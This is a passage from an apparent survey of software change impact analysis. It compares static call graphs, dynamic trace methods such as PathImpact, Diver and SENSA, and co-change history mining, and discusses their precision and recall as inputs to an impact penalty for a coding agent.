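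In a whole program, a slicing tool must also follow values into and out of other methods. Two names may often refer to the same object, and unless the tool can rule this out, it must assume that a change made through one name affects any code that uses the other. These cautious assumptions make slices larger. *Probabilistic Slicing for Predictive Impact Analysis* reports that static slices are often too large to be of much practical use, and *Change impact graphs* notes that a single slice may contain as much as 30% of an application's code.

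The best-known attempt to use slicing in industry comes from ABB, an engineering company. *Practical Change Impact Analysis Based on Static Program Slicing* (Acharya and Robinson, 2011) describes Imp, a tool built to analyse every new set of edits as part of the daily build, which turns the current source code into a working program. Acharya and Robinson applied Imp to more than a million lines of C and C++. They found that slicing scales well to programs of a few thousand lines and can support precise impact analysis there, but that routine use on large, changing systems raises further problems. They described their results as promising and knew of no earlier study of static impact analysis on industrial systems of this kind.

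Musco and colleagues were less hopeful, citing the ABB work as an example of analysis that is very precise but slow and unable to scale. They also used JavaPDG, which builds a graph of statements before it extracts the call graph. It took 16 minutes for the smallest of their ten projects, more than 40 hours for the largest, and over four days in total. Those timings come from one tool of that period, so they do not show that slicing has to be this slow.

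### Calls that are not in the code

More detail does not help if a link is missing, as when reflection hid the call from op to mul in the toy program. The name of the method to call might be in a configuration file, or the program might build it from pieces of text at run time.

Callbacks cause the same problem on a larger scale. A callback is a method that a programmer writes for a framework to call. A framework is ready-made code that runs the programmer's code at the right moments, for example when somebody presses a button. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a background task in an Android app. The programmer writes a method called doInBackground, and elsewhere in the app calls execute to start the task. The Android framework supplies execute and then runs doInBackground itself. A tool that reads only the app finds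 a call that leads nowhere and a method that nothing calls. A backward search from doInBackground therefore stops immediately and never reaches the screen that started the task.

Web software has similar gaps. In Spring, a popular Java framework, a programmer can label a method @PostConstruct, and the framework will run it after creating the object. Samhi, Miltenberger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do you have 5 min?* that the programmer's own code never calls the method. They add that documentation of these mechanisms is incomplete and that frequent updates make any list of them hard to maintain.

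Some code is unavailable when the analysis runs. An app can download part of its code from a server, or store part in encrypted form and decrypt it later. Java programs can also call native code, such as C, which may create objects that a Java analysis does not detect.

When a static analysis tool misses one method, it can also miss many others that the method calls, directly or indirectly. Samhi, Just and colleagues found that about one in six of the methods that ran in an average app had no caller inside the app. Such methods made up only about 20% of those the tools missed. The other 80% were methods that they called, directly or indirectly.

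Attempts to patch particular gaps have achieved little. An earlier project had collected a list of 19,510 possible callbacks from the Android framework, but Samhi, Just and colleagues calculated that it would have accounted for only 379 of the roughly 1.08 million methods that ran in their experiment. For reflection, Musco and colleagues suggest that a tool could at least warn that its prediction may be incomplete, because the source code usually shows that a program uses reflection even if it does not show which methods the program will call.

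### How complete are call graphs?

Three studies have compared static call graphs with records of what programs do when run, to measure how much the graphs leave out. The graphs ranged from nearly complete to nearly useless.

In *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice*, Sui, Dietrich and colleagues (2020) measured the recall of static call graphs by running Java programs with their built-in tests and automatically generated ones. The median recall was 0.884. Special support for features such as reflection raised it to 0.935 but made the analysis much slower. Fewer misses came from reflective calls than from objects that native code creates or handles and from calls that the Java virtual machine, the program that runs Java code, makes itself.

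Samhi, Just and colleagues tested 13 tools on 1,000 Android apps. They fed each app random taps and other inputs for five minutes, recorded which methods ran, and checked whether the tools' static graphs contained them. On average, the tools missed 61% of the methods. To compare the tools fairly, they used only the 126 apps that every tool could analyse, which were probably among the simplest. Even graphs built with class hierarchy analysis, the most cautious technique, missed at least 40%. The tools were also slower than Musco's experiment might suggest. On average, they finished a graph within an hour for only 58% of the apps.

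Shortcuts in the tools explain part of that 61%. Seven of the 13 read only the main code file of each app, even if the app had others. One tool began its search only from threads, strands of a program that run side by side, so it missed nearly everything. When the researchers contacted the tools' developers, five replied. None were surprised, and they said they had not aimed for a complete graph.

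In *Total Recall?*, Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024) studied fewer programs in more depth. They chose one starting point in each of four Java programs, such as the method that converts an image file. From there they ran the program on publicly available inputs, inputs they had written to reach unexplored code, and inputs from a fuzzer, a tool that alters inputs at random and keeps those that exercise something new. They then compared eight static graphs with the recorded calls.

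For Jasml, a small program that works with compiled Java code, every graph had at least 99.5% recall and about 96% precision for methods. The results for Batik, a graphics toolkit, were much worse and depended on whether one counted methods or the calls between them.

| Type of graph for Batik (tool) | Methods: precision / recall | Calls: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Class hierarchy (OPAL) | 7.3% / 97.6% | 0.9% / 93.1% |
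| Rapid type (WALA) | 10.5% / 92.8% | 1.1% / 87.5% |
| Control flow (OPAL) | 44.6% / 62.3% | 21.6% / 58.2% |
| Control flow (Doop) | 48.8% / 65.4% | 21.6% / 30.0% |

Rapid type analysis reduces false alarms by ignoring any class for which it finds no code that creates objects. Control flow analysis goes further and tracks which objects can reach each call. Recall can be far lower for calls than for methods because a graph may contain a method but only one of the many calls to it. An impact analysis that searches backwards for callers needs those calls, so the right-hand column is more relevant here.

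The more precise methods can also fail completely. Xerces, a library for reading XML files, uses reflection to create its main object from a class name in a system setting. None of the control flow tools identified the class, so their graphs contained no methods from the core of Xerces. The class hierarchy graphs, which do not check whether a program creates an object, still contained over 99% of the methods that ran.

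This may help explain why the other two studies disagree. Sui and colleagues found that extra precision made little difference to recall, while Samhi, Just and colleagues found that it made recall much worse. In FlowDroid, a widely used Android tool, the class hierarchy version missed an average of 1,294 executed methods per app, and the most precise version missed 1,965. Android creates many of an app's objects itself, so analyses that rely on seeing where objects are created would probably lose more recall there than in ordinary Java programs.

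### Reading the recall figures

Any recall figure also depends on what the recorded runs happened to exercise. Helm and colleagues worked out how much. Let r be the measured recall, and let c be the share of all possible calls that the recorded runs covered. Then:

r · c ≤ true recall ≤ 1 − (1 − r) · c

The lower limit assumes that the static graph contains none of the unrecorded calls, and the upper limit assumes it contains all of them. If r is 0.9 and c is 0.5, the true recall could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. The measured precision is always a lower limit, because better recordings can only turn apparent false alarms into correct links.

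The five-minute Android runs covered just 8% of the apps' methods on average. Samhi, Just and colleagues argue that this low coverage makes their findings conservative. That holds for the number of missed methods, which can only grow as more code runs, but the percentage missed could fall. With r at 0.39 and c at 0.08, the formula allows a true recall between 0.03 and 0.95. This range is only a rough illustration, as some of the unexecuted code can probably never run, but it shows that five minutes of random input leaves the true recall very uncertain.

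Running tests covers more code but can distort the comparison in another way. Tests directly call many methods that the program would never call. A static graph that starts from the program's main method correctly omits them, but a comparison with test runs counts them as misses. Helm and colleagues show that this can make precision and recall arbitrarily wrong.

So the figures differ because the studies used different programs, tools and recordings, and sometimes counted different things. I would not expect any one of them to predict the recall for a new project.%%

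The three studies also measured the recall of call graphs, not of impact prediction, since none of them changed a program to see what would break. A single missing link can hide every effect if it is near the edit, but may not matter elsewhere. Suppose that each link has a 90% chance of being in the graph, independently of the others. A path of five links would be complete 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). But a test is often connected to the changed method by several paths, and one complete path is enough to predict its failure. Even a perfect call graph, though, would miss effects that travel through a field or a file.

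### What no analysis can compute

Better tools could close many of these gaps, but no tool can close them all. A method might run a long calculation and call mul only if the calculation finishes. The link to mul is then real only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program. Computing the true call graph is therefore undecidable, meaning no algorithm gets it right in all cases. Helm and colleagues cite a more general theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953. Whether an edit changes a program's behaviour at all is also undecidable.

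Under the theorem, an algorithm can still be exactly right about many programs, and it can avoid misses in every program if it accepts enough false alarms. A call graph is sound if it includes every call that could happen at run time, which is equivalent to a "safe" impact prediction. For a reflective call whose target is unknown, a sound analysis might have to add links to almost every method in the program. Musco and colleagues reject this approach because it would produce far too many false alarms.

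Most tools make a compromise that researchers call soundiness. They treat most features of a language cautiously, as a sound analysis would, but deliberately ignore a few that are too difficult, such as reflection or native code. This compromise is sensible as long as users know what the tool ignores and how often their programs rely on it. Samhi, Just and colleagues complain that papers on new analyses often include only a formulaic remark about soundness and do not acknowledge the scale of the problem.

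The danger for an agent is that an impact set may be small only because the analysis missed dependencies. A method with no callers in the graph may be unused, or a framework may call it every time the program starts. An impact penalty based on the graph would be equally low for editing either one. If the tool reported which features it had skipped, the agent's designer could at least add a penalty for the uncertainty. Recording a program as it runs can also fill some gaps. When Samhi, Miltenberger and colleagues added methods seen in five minutes of running to FlowDroid's starting points, the average graph grew from 50,626 to 65,534 methods.

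### Build files and artwork

Call graphs also leave out the large part of a software project that is not code. *Towards an Enhanced Dependency Graph* (Meidani, 2022) extends dependency graphs to two kinds of files that impact analysis usually ignores.

Build files specify which source files go into each version of a product. The Linux kernel has more than 10,000 settings that affect which files are included. A programmer may intend a change only for Windows and accidentally alter the Mac version too. Meidani's tool, DiPiDi, reads the build files without running them and lists which products each source file can affect and under which settings.

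Meidani tested DiPiDi by asking 32 participants to identify which products a change would affect. Those using DiPiDi had F-scores 36 percentage points higher on average than those using an existing impact analysis tool, and took 42% less time. Because there were so few participants, Meidani makes no general claim about the size of the benefit. The F-scores measure how well people did with the tool, so they don't show how accurate its graph is.

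A dependency graph can also include files made by people who don't write code. At Ubisoft, a video game company, Meidani built a graph that links source code to textures, animations, music and 3D models. Code files were fairly easy to link, because each one lists the files it includes. Data files also refer to other files. A 3D object may refer to material files, which refer to colour textures. Finding these references required a separate reader for each file format.

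Meidani connected the code to the artists' files through classes that programmers write for artists to use, such as one that moves a 3D model from one point to another. The name of the class appears in both places, so a tool can match them.

Meidani then analysed 4,256 revisions of a recently released game and found that 41% of the source code changes affected other teams' files. This figure is based on links in the graph, so it probably includes some false alarms of the kind that call graphs produce. But an analysis limited to code could not have found any of these effects.

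About 66% of the revisions left the dependency graph unchanged, compared with 78% in an earlier study of code alone. An agent could therefore often rely on a graph from before its latest edit. For the remaining third, it would need to update the graph. Rereading every data file is slow, so Meidani's tool rereads only those that changed. Matching names was easier in this game because its programmers avoided loading graphics files dynamically. In a project that loads them dynamically, Meidani expects dependencies to also run from code to data.

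## Dynamic analysis of program runs

Dynamic analysis predicts impact from recordings of a program as it runs, usually on its own tests. This fills one of the gaps in a static call graph, because a method appears in the recording whether it was called directly, through reflection or by a framework. In the toy arithmetic program, the call graph missed testOp because op calls mul through reflection. A recording of testOp would show mul starting while op and testOp were still running. The prediction would then contain all three tests, two of which fail, so precision would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 and recall from 1/2 to 1.

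The drawback is that a recording covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

### PathImpact

*Whole Program Path-Based Dynamic Impact Analysis* (Law and Rothermel, 2003) introduced PathImpact, a technique based on the observation that a change to a method can only affect what happens after that method starts. PathImpact records when each method starts and when it returns. To predict the impact of changing a method, it lists the method itself, every method that starts later, and every method that the program later returns to.

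In one of their examples, the recording (or trace) of a run looks like this:

M B r A C D r E r r r r x

Each capital letter marks the start of a procedure, r marks a return, and x marks the end of the program. Suppose someone plans to change E. Nothing starts after E, so only the returns matter:

1. Search forward from E. Four returns follow. One belongs to E itself, so three other procedures finish after it.
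2. Search backwards for those three, skipping any procedure that had already returned. D and B had returned before E started. C, A and M had not.
3. Return E, C, A and M as the predicted impact set.

Both A and B can call C in this program, so a call graph cannot show whether an effect that passes from E to C goes on to A, to B or to both. The trace shows that in this run it went to A. If there are several traces, PathImpact makes a prediction from each and combines the predictions.

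PathImpact doesn't need the source code, because it can add its recording instructions to the compiled program. Traces can become very long, so it compresses them by replacing repeated sequences with short symbols, which works especially well for loops. Law and Rothermel tested it on a real software system with a large set of changes. Its predictions were far more accurate than those from a call graph and, relative to the recorded behaviour, more precise than those from static slicing. They acknowledge that, in exchange, the predictions are no longer safe.

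### Two timestamps per method

A later refinement called execute-after sequences gets the same answer without keeping the trace. As the program runs, a counter goes up by one each time a method starts or the program returns to one. For each method, the tool stores only the count at its first event and the count at its last. A method x is in the predicted impact set for a change to m if:

last(x) ≥ first(m)

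This loses nothing, because PathImpact combines its results over every execution of m, and anything that follows a later execution also follows the first.

Cai and Santelices illustrate the method with a six-method program. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
M0():      if M1(4, -3) > 0: M4()
M1(f, z):  M2(f + z); return M3(f, 1)
M2(m):     if m > 0: M5()
M3(a, b):  return b*b - a
M4():      t = 10
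M5():      return t > 10
```

M0 calls M1, which calls M2 with the value 1. Since 1 is positive, M2 calls M5. M1 then calls M3, which returns 1 − 4, or −3. M1 passes this back to M0, and because −3 is not positive, M0 never calls M4.

| Method | First event | Last event | Predicted if M2 changes | Predicted if M3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 0 | 8 | yes | yes |
| M1 | 1 | 7 | yes | yes |
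| M2 | 2 | 4 | yes | no |
| M3 | 6 | 6 | yes | yes |
| M4 | never ran | never ran | no | no |
| M5 | 3 | 3 | yes | no |

M2 starts at event 2, and every other method that ran has its last event after that. The prediction for M2 is therefore M0, M1, M2, M3 and M5. M3 starts at event 6, after M2 and M5 have finished.

The published version of execute-after sequences did not account for errors that no method handles. If M3 stopped with such an error, the program would never return normally to M1 or M0, so their last events would come before M3 started and both would be missing from M3's impact set. Cai and Santelices fixed this before testing the technique by wrapping every method in code that catches the error, records the event and passes the error on.

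A rival technique, CoverageImpact, records only which methods ran in each execution, not their order, so it cannot show that M2 and M5 had finished before M3 began. Orso, Apiwattanapong and colleagues found in *An Empirical Comparison of Dynamic Impact Analysis Algorithms* that it had lower overhead than PathImpact but was considerably less precise. Execute-after sequences removed most of that advantage, since storing two numbers per method adds almost as little overhead as storing coverage. Another technique, InfluenceDynamic, improved precision by only 3–4% with about ten times the overhead. Cai and Santelices therefore chose PathImpact with execute-after sequences for their accuracy study, as the option with the best known balance of precision and overhead.

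### Predictions against real effects

Suppose a programmer changes the condition in M2 from m > 0 to m < 0. M2 no longer calls M5, and nothing else in the run changes. The prediction included five methods, but the change affects only M2 and M5, so precision is 0.4 (2/5), recall is 1, and the F-score is 0.57. The other three are false alarms, included because they run after M2 starts, even though they don't use anything it does.

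Cai and Santelices found such real effects automatically with execution differencing. This technique runs the old and new versions on the same input, lists every statement each run executes and the value it computes, and compares the lists. For this change, the lists differ only at the condition in M2, the call to M5 and the comparison inside M5. Clocks and random numbers would produce differences unrelated to the change, so the researchers held their values constant in the four programs that relied on them. They also worked out the effects of a few changes to two small programs by hand, and their answers matched the automatic ones every time.

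They then tested the predictions on three kinds of change:

- **Random changes.** They replaced the value computed at a single statement with a random one, for 7,560 statements in eight Java programs of 290 to 102,400 lines. To imitate bug fixes, they treated the altered program as the old version and the original as the repaired one.
- **Seeded faults.** They used repairs to 28 faults that other researchers had planted in four of the programs.
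- **Developers' commits.** They went through 330 revisions of three Apache projects. About two thirds touched only comments, declarations or code that no test ran, which left 113 pairs of versions to compare.

| Kind of change | Average precision | Average recall | Average F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one method at a time | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Random, ten methods at a time | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
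| Seeded faults | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Developers' commits | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

So at least half of the predicted methods were usually false alarms, and the predictions usually missed almost half of the methods that changed behaviour. The average F-scores are again lower than the average precision and recall would give, because some predictions had high precision but low recall, or the reverse. *Estimating the Accuracy of Dynamic Change-Impact Analysis using Sensitivity Analysis*, an earlier version of the study by Cai, Santelices and Xu that did not include the commits, reported similar precision (47–52%) and recall (56–87%).

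For single random changes, the predicted and actual sets were similar in size, averaging 72 and 59 methods, but differed considerably in which methods they contained. The worst case was BCEL, a library for compiled Java code. Its average prediction listed 258 methods, of which 232 were false alarms, and still missed 63 of the 89 methods that the change affected.

Precision was highest in programs whose parts feed into one another, because a method that runs later in such a program probably uses the earlier results. It was 0.70 for XML-security, an encryption library, and 0.29 for BCEL. But even in a scheduling program with only 24 methods, 18 methods were predicted to be affected by a change to one number, and 10 of them never used that number, directly or indirectly.

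The high recall on seeded faults deserves some caution. With only 28 changes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 1. The two smallest programs, with recall of 1.00 and 0.99, raise the average, while recall in XML-security was 0.64.

Cai and Santelices conclude that the technique does worse on developers' changes than on artificial ones. This is clearly true of precision, but less clear for recall. Three programs appear in both the random and the commit experiments, in similar though not always identical versions:

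| Program | Single random changes: precision / recall | Commits: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.24 / 0.56 |
| XML-security | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| PDFBox | 0.58 / 0.45 | 0.38 / 0.38 |

Precision is lower for commits in all three, but recall is higher in two. One likely reason for the lower precision is that a random replacement always changes a value, while a developer may tidy up a method without changing much of what it computes.

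*A Reflection on the Predictive Accuracy of Dynamic Impact Analysis* (Cai, 2020) discusses the study's influence on research over the following five years and where the field might go. It does not revise the accuracy figures.

### Code that runs only after the change

A change can't affect what has already happened, but PathImpact can still miss some of the change's effects because the recording comes from the old version of the program, and the new version may run differently.

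Suppose a programmer changes M3 to return a\*a − b instead of b\*b − a. M3 now returns 15. M1 passes this value to M0, which calls M4 for the first time because the value is positive. The change affects M0, M1, M3 and M4, but the prediction contains only the first three, because M4 never ran in the old version. Precision is 1 and recall is 3/4.

The input is the same before and after the change, and its recording is complete, so this problem is separate from having too few tests. Another test might happen to run M4 after M3, which would add M4 to the combined prediction, but nothing in this recording could add it.

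The problem is worst when the old version stops early. If a program crashes halfway through, the recording ends there and omits the code that would run after a repair. An agent asked to fix a crash would face this situation. Cai and Santelices separated out the 1,765 random changes for which the old run had at most half as many events as the new one. Recall for these was 0.38, compared with 0.60 for the rest. In Ant, a build tool, the average prediction in this group listed 50 methods when the repair affected 422.

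Precision for the same group was 0.78, compared with 0.39 for the rest. Cai and Santelices suggest that methods running soon after the changed one are more likely to depend on it. A predictor could perhaps use this by giving less weight to methods that run much later.

Short recordings only partly explain the low recall. None of the commits involved a significantly shortened run, and their recall was still only 0.50. Cai and Santelices inspected five random changes in XML-security with recall near zero and found that the old and new runs were about equally long but mostly executed different code.

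These figures also depend on the tests, because the predicted and actual sets both come from the same ones. An effect that no test exercises is in neither set and doesn't count as a miss. In the cleo case, recordings of the agent's own tests would probably not have included a decorator used alone, so the study's method would have counted that regression as no impact. Other kinds of evidence can point to code that no recording contains, and the tool Caprese combines run-time analysis with a project's change history.

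### Diver: removing false alarms

PathImpact's false alarms come from treating "runs later" as if it meant "depends on". Cai, in *Hybrid Program Dependence Approximation for Effective Dynamic Impact Prediction*, presents a tool called Diver that checks the difference. It works in three stages:

1. Before running the program, build a static graph of its data and control dependencies, as for slicing but in a lighter, more approximate form.
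2. Run the tests and record the full trace of method starts and returns.
3. Walk through the trace from the changed method onwards, and add a method to the impact set only if a dependency leads to it from a method already in the set.

In the third stage, how far an effect can spread depends on how the dependency carries a value. An effect carried by an argument or a return value can reach only the next method in the trace, while one carried by a field can reach any later method that reads the field.

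In the six-method program, M2 returns and stores nothing, and only determines whether M5 runs. Diver would therefore reduce the prediction for M2 from five methods to M2 and M5, which are exactly the methods affected by the change from m > 0 to m < 0.

Cai tested Diver on ten Java programs, computing the impact set of every method that the tests ran. On average, Diver's sets were 35% as large as PathImpact's, ranging from 17% for BCEL to 71% for the tiny scheduling program. The median set shrank from 151 methods to 11. For methods that developers had changed in commits, the average was 50%. The highest figure was 76%, for PDFBox, probably because its methods depend heavily on one another.

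The savings come at a cost in time and storage:

| | PathImpact with execute-after sequences | Diver |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the program | 5 seconds to 3 minutes | 6 seconds to 2 hours |
| Answering one question, average | 0.1 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Answering one question, median | 0.1 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Recorded data, average | 0.4 MB | 25 MB |

Diver's preparation took less than 13 minutes for eight of the ten programs. Cai suggests running it overnight for larger ones, which is reasonable for a team that plans a few changes a day. But an agent may edit the same program dozens of times in an hour, and the graph is valid for only one version. An online variant computes impact sets while the program runs and stores no trace. It halved the average time needed to answer all possible questions about a program together, but it needs the same preparation.

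Recording more detail about each run added little precision. *A Framework for Cost-Effective Dependence-Based Dynamic Impact Analysis* also recorded which statements ran and which objects each name referred to. Across seven programs, this reduced the impact sets from 38% of PathImpact's size to 34%, while the average time per query rose from 26 to 35 seconds. Most of the reduction evidently comes from the static graph. *DIAPRO* reports that before static graphs were combined with recordings of runs, most techniques were either fast but too imprecise or more precise but too slow.

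Cai reports that Diver has 100% recall. He compared its predictions with dynamic slices, which trace dependencies between the statements that ran, and with a manual inspection of 20 methods per program. Both checks used the unchanged program, so they show that Diver keeps every method that depended on the chosen one in the recorded runs, but not that it would predict every effect of an edit. Its prediction for M3 would still omit M4, because M4 never ran. Diver's recall on real edits can't exceed PathImpact's, because its sets are always subsets of PathImpact's.

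Diver's recall could be lower than PathImpact's. Suppose the six-method program had a seventh method, M6, that runs last and prints t. The edit to M3 makes M4 run, M4 sets t to 10, and M6 prints a new value. PathImpact would include M6 because it runs after M3. Diver would remove it, because the only chain of dependencies from M3 to M6 goes through M4, which is not in the trace. How often this happens is unclear. If it is rare, Diver would roughly double PathImpact's precision on developers' commits and leave recall at about 0.5.

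### SENSA: changing values to see what responds

The missing methods are hard to predict from a recording because they run only when some value is different. Cai, Jiang and colleagues, in *SENSA* (2014), address this by making the values different. Given a statement that someone may change, SENSA runs the tests once normally and then many more times, each time replacing the value that the statement computes. It compares each altered run with the normal one and gives every statement s a score:

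frequency(s) = altered runs in which s behaves differently / all altered runs

They demonstrate it on a short function that takes two numbers, n and s:

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Copies n into g |
| 2 | Checks whether g is between 1 and 6. If so, the function continues with line 3, and otherwise it skips to line 6 |
| 3 | Subtracts g from 7, multiplies the result by 5 and adds it to s |
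| 4 | Checks whether g is exactly 6 |
| 5 | Raises s by 10%, but only if line 4 found a 6. The function then skips to line 8 |
| 6 | Resets s to zero |
| 7 | Prints a warning about the value of g |
| 8 | Returns s |

With n at 2 and s at 10, the function returns 35. Suppose a developer wants to know what depends on line 1 and considers only the valid values of g, from 1 to 6. SENSA reruns the function with g set to 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the function returns 40, 30, 25, 20 and 16.5.

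| Lines | Frequency | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 8 | 1 | Their values differ in every altered run |
| 4 and 5 | 0.2 | They respond only when g is 6 |
| 2, 6 and 7 | 0 | g is always valid, so line 2 never changes and lines 6 and 7 never run |

Now the developer changes line 1 to g = n + 2. On the two inputs in the example, where n is 2 and 4, this affects lines 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8, which are exactly the lines with a score above zero. A dynamic slice misses line 5 because that line didn't run in the original program, just as PathImpact missed M4. Static slicing includes line 5 but ranks it among the least likely to be affected, and it ranks line 2 near the top, though the change doesn't affect it.

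SENSA would also have found M4. If it replaced the value M3 computes, every positive replacement would make M0 call M4. If random replacements were positive half the time, M4's frequency would be about 0.5.

To measure the benefit, Cai and colleagues had SENSA, static slicing and dynamic slicing each rank statements by how likely a change was to affect them. They then estimated how far down each list a developer would have to read to find everything that an actual bug fix affected. SENSA's rankings were more accurate than those of either form of slicing, by a statistically significant margin. In *Prioritizing Change-Impact Analysis via Semantic Program-Dependence Quantification*, Cai, Santelices and Jiang later extended the comparison to six Java programs and again found that SENSA made better use of a developer's time.

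Of the techniques in this family, its scores come closest to the likelihood of each effect, which an impact penalty would need. But the scores depend on which replacements are chosen. If g could also be 0, 7 or 8, the frequency of lines 2, 6 and 7 would rise from 0 to 3/8, although the program and the planned edit would be the same. The scores also don't measure the size of an effect, so line 8 has a frequency of 1 whether the result changes by 5 or by 5,000.

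SENSA needs at least one test that reaches the statement and a program that behaves the same way each time it runs. It can directly replace only numbers, true-or-false values and text, so studying an effect on a more complicated object requires changing the simple values inside it. Running time is the more obvious obstacle, because repeating a 6.5-minute set of tests, like the slowest in Musco and colleagues' experiment, for 20 replacements would take more than two hours for a single statement if every test reached it.

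An agent that has already drafted its edit can run the old and new versions in a scratch copy and compare them statement by statement, instead of guessing at replacement values. Cai and Santelices did this to find the actual impact sets. For the inputs the agent tries, the comparison would show every change in behaviour, including those that no test checks for. However, three of PDFBox's 32 tests produced so much data that the comparison ran out of memory on a machine with 80 GB.

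## Prediction from change history and learned models

Co-change mining searches a project's commit history for files or functions that programmers have often changed together, and predicts that they will need changing together again. It doesn't need a call graph or a recording of the program running, so it works on any kind of file. In PostgreSQL, a database system, programmers changed two manual pages about user accounts together in 11 commits, and each time they also changed two pages about creating and deleting databases. The pages share options and examples, a connection that no analysis of the program code would find.

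### Support and confidence

Suppose a small online shop has the following history:

| Commit | Files changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | tax, invoice, help page |
| 2 | tax, invoice |
| 3 | tax, invoice, discount |
| 4 | tax, help page |
| 5 | login, help page |

A programmer is about to change the tax file. Two numbers measure the evidence for a rule of the form "if A changes, B changes too":

support = commits that changed both A and B / all commits

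confidence = commits that changed both A and B / commits that changed A

| Rule | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| tax → invoice | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| tax → help page | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| tax → discount | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| tax → login | 0 | 0 |

Confidence depends on the direction of the rule. Every commit that changed the invoice file also changed the tax file, so invoice → tax has a confidence of 1, with the same support as tax → invoice. High confidence can also come from very little evidence. If a file has changed only once, every rule from it to another file in that commit has a confidence of 1, so tools usually consider both support and confidence.

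### Which past commits count

Programmers have often changed several items before they ask for a prediction, and tools differ in which past commits they use to make it. ROSE, the tool in *Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes* (Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues, 2005), uses only commits that include every item in the current change. TARMAQ, from *Generalizing the Analysis of Evolutionary Coupling for Software Change Impact Analysis* (Rolfsnes, Di Alesio and colleagues, 2016), uses the commits that share the most items with the current change.

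Suppose the shop's programmer has changed tax, invoice and login. No past commit includes all three, so ROSE makes no prediction. Commits 1, 2 and 3 each include two of them, so TARMAQ uses those commits and suggests the help page and the discount file, each with a confidence of 1/3. If a past commit had included all three, the two tools would have given the same answer. Moonen, Rolfsnes and colleagues (2018) report in *What are the effects of history length and age* that ROSE's strict rule prevents it from making a prediction in more than half of cases. A third algorithm counts every commit that includes any of the changed items. It answers more often, but some of its suggestions have little to do with the change as a whole.

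To test ROSE, Zimmermann and colleagues took commits from eight open-source projects, gave the tool one changed item from each, and checked whether it could predict the rest. It made suggestions 66% of the time, with an average precision of 29% and recall of 33%. When it did make suggestions, the top three included a correct one in 70% of cases. This rose to 90% for GCC, a mature compiler. Results were worst for KOffice, an office suite that programmers kept adding features to.

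They also tested ROSE as a final check before a commit. They removed one item from each commit and set the tool to warn only when its confidence was at least 0.9. It warned in 3% of cases, and about three quarters of those warnings included the missing item. For complete commits, it gave a false alarm 2% of the time. A coding agent could run such a check on every commit with little inconvenience, but the check would miss most omissions.

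The most recent history matters most for prediction. Moonen and colleagues scored predictions for 19 systems from 0 to 1 by how near the top of the list the correct items appeared. Leaving out the latest 1,000 commits lowered the average score from 0.22 to 0.14. An agent that commits often would therefore need to update its rules often, which is quick because a ROSE query takes about half a second.

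The items people overlook may differ from those a researcher removes from finished commits as a test. In *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes*, Ramadhanty, Pârtachi and colleagues (2026) looked for real omissions in 17 Apache projects by pairing changes that had introduced a bug with the later commits that fixed it. They counted a file as overlooked if the fix changed it but the original change did not, even though the file already existed. Of the 2,428 pairs, 46% had at least one overlooked file.

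Co-change rules could have identified about 70% of the overlooked files, but often far down a long list. When a single commit had introduced the bug, the top 20 suggestions included an overlooked file in only 39% of cases.

### Combining history with recorded runs

A recent experiment on JavaScript confirms that change history and recordings of a running program reveal different things. *Caprese* (Tavakoli and Alimadadi, 2026) describes a tool that can use either source or both. Its history mode looks for groups of functions that have changed together. Its run-time mode runs the program's tests and records calls, callbacks, events, timers and shared data, then ranks functions by how few links separate them from the change.

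They tested the tool on ten applications for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a web browser. They randomly chose 100 sets of changed functions, ten from each application's history. Two people, one of them not an author, worked out by hand which other functions each set of changes might affect. The table gives the tool's average precision among its top 5, 20 and 60 suggestions.

| Method | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 60 |
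|---|---|---|---|
| TARMAQ | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Caprese, history | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Caprese, run-time | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Caprese, both | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Run-time evidence was best for a short list and history for a long one. The combined list was never the best on average, even though the two sources found largely different functions. An average of 77.4% of the relevant functions in its top 60 came from only one source (34.5% from history and 42.9% from run-time evidence). The problem seems to be the order of the combined list, which puts functions found by both sources first and then alternates between the two sources for the rest.

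*Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript* (Tavakoli and Alimadadi, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes links between functions that showed up in the change history but not in the recordings. Some functions contained near-copies of the same logic. Others communicated through a file, database or cache, or used the same web address or error code. The rest were in code that no test ran.

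The history figures are probably higher than a tool would achieve in everyday use. Caprese learned from all the other commits in each project, including those made after the change it was predicting. If a programmer forgot to update a function and fixed it a week later, the fix could have helped the tool predict the omission. An agent has no access to later commits. Tavakoli and Alimadadi also didn't report recall, so it is unclear how many affected functions the tool missed. They acknowledge that the hand-made reference sets may be incomplete, and they did not test whether the differences between methods were statistically significant.

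### Changing together without affecting each other

Co-change is evidence about what programmers did, which is different from what their changes caused. The confidence of 0.75 for tax → invoice estimates how often someone who edits the tax file also edits the invoice file. An impact penalty requires a prediction of what will happen to invoices if the agent edits only the tax file.

Two files can change together without either affecting the other. A new version of a library may require edits to both, or a programmer may put two unrelated jobs in one commit. A link inferred from co-change may also be out of date, or run in only one direction. For example, a function and its test often change together, but editing the test doesn't affect the function. *GitCF* (Kitabayashi and Kobayashi, 2026) cites a study of Apache projects in which 91% of the pairs linked by co-change had no static dependency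 between them. Some of those pairs must be real connections that static analysis misses, and others coincidences, but we can't tell from the percentage alone how many there are of each.

One function can also break another even if the two never change together. In the toy arithmetic program, pow calls mul, so a fault in mul can break pow. The repair changes only mul, so the two may never appear in the same commit, however often mul breaks pow.

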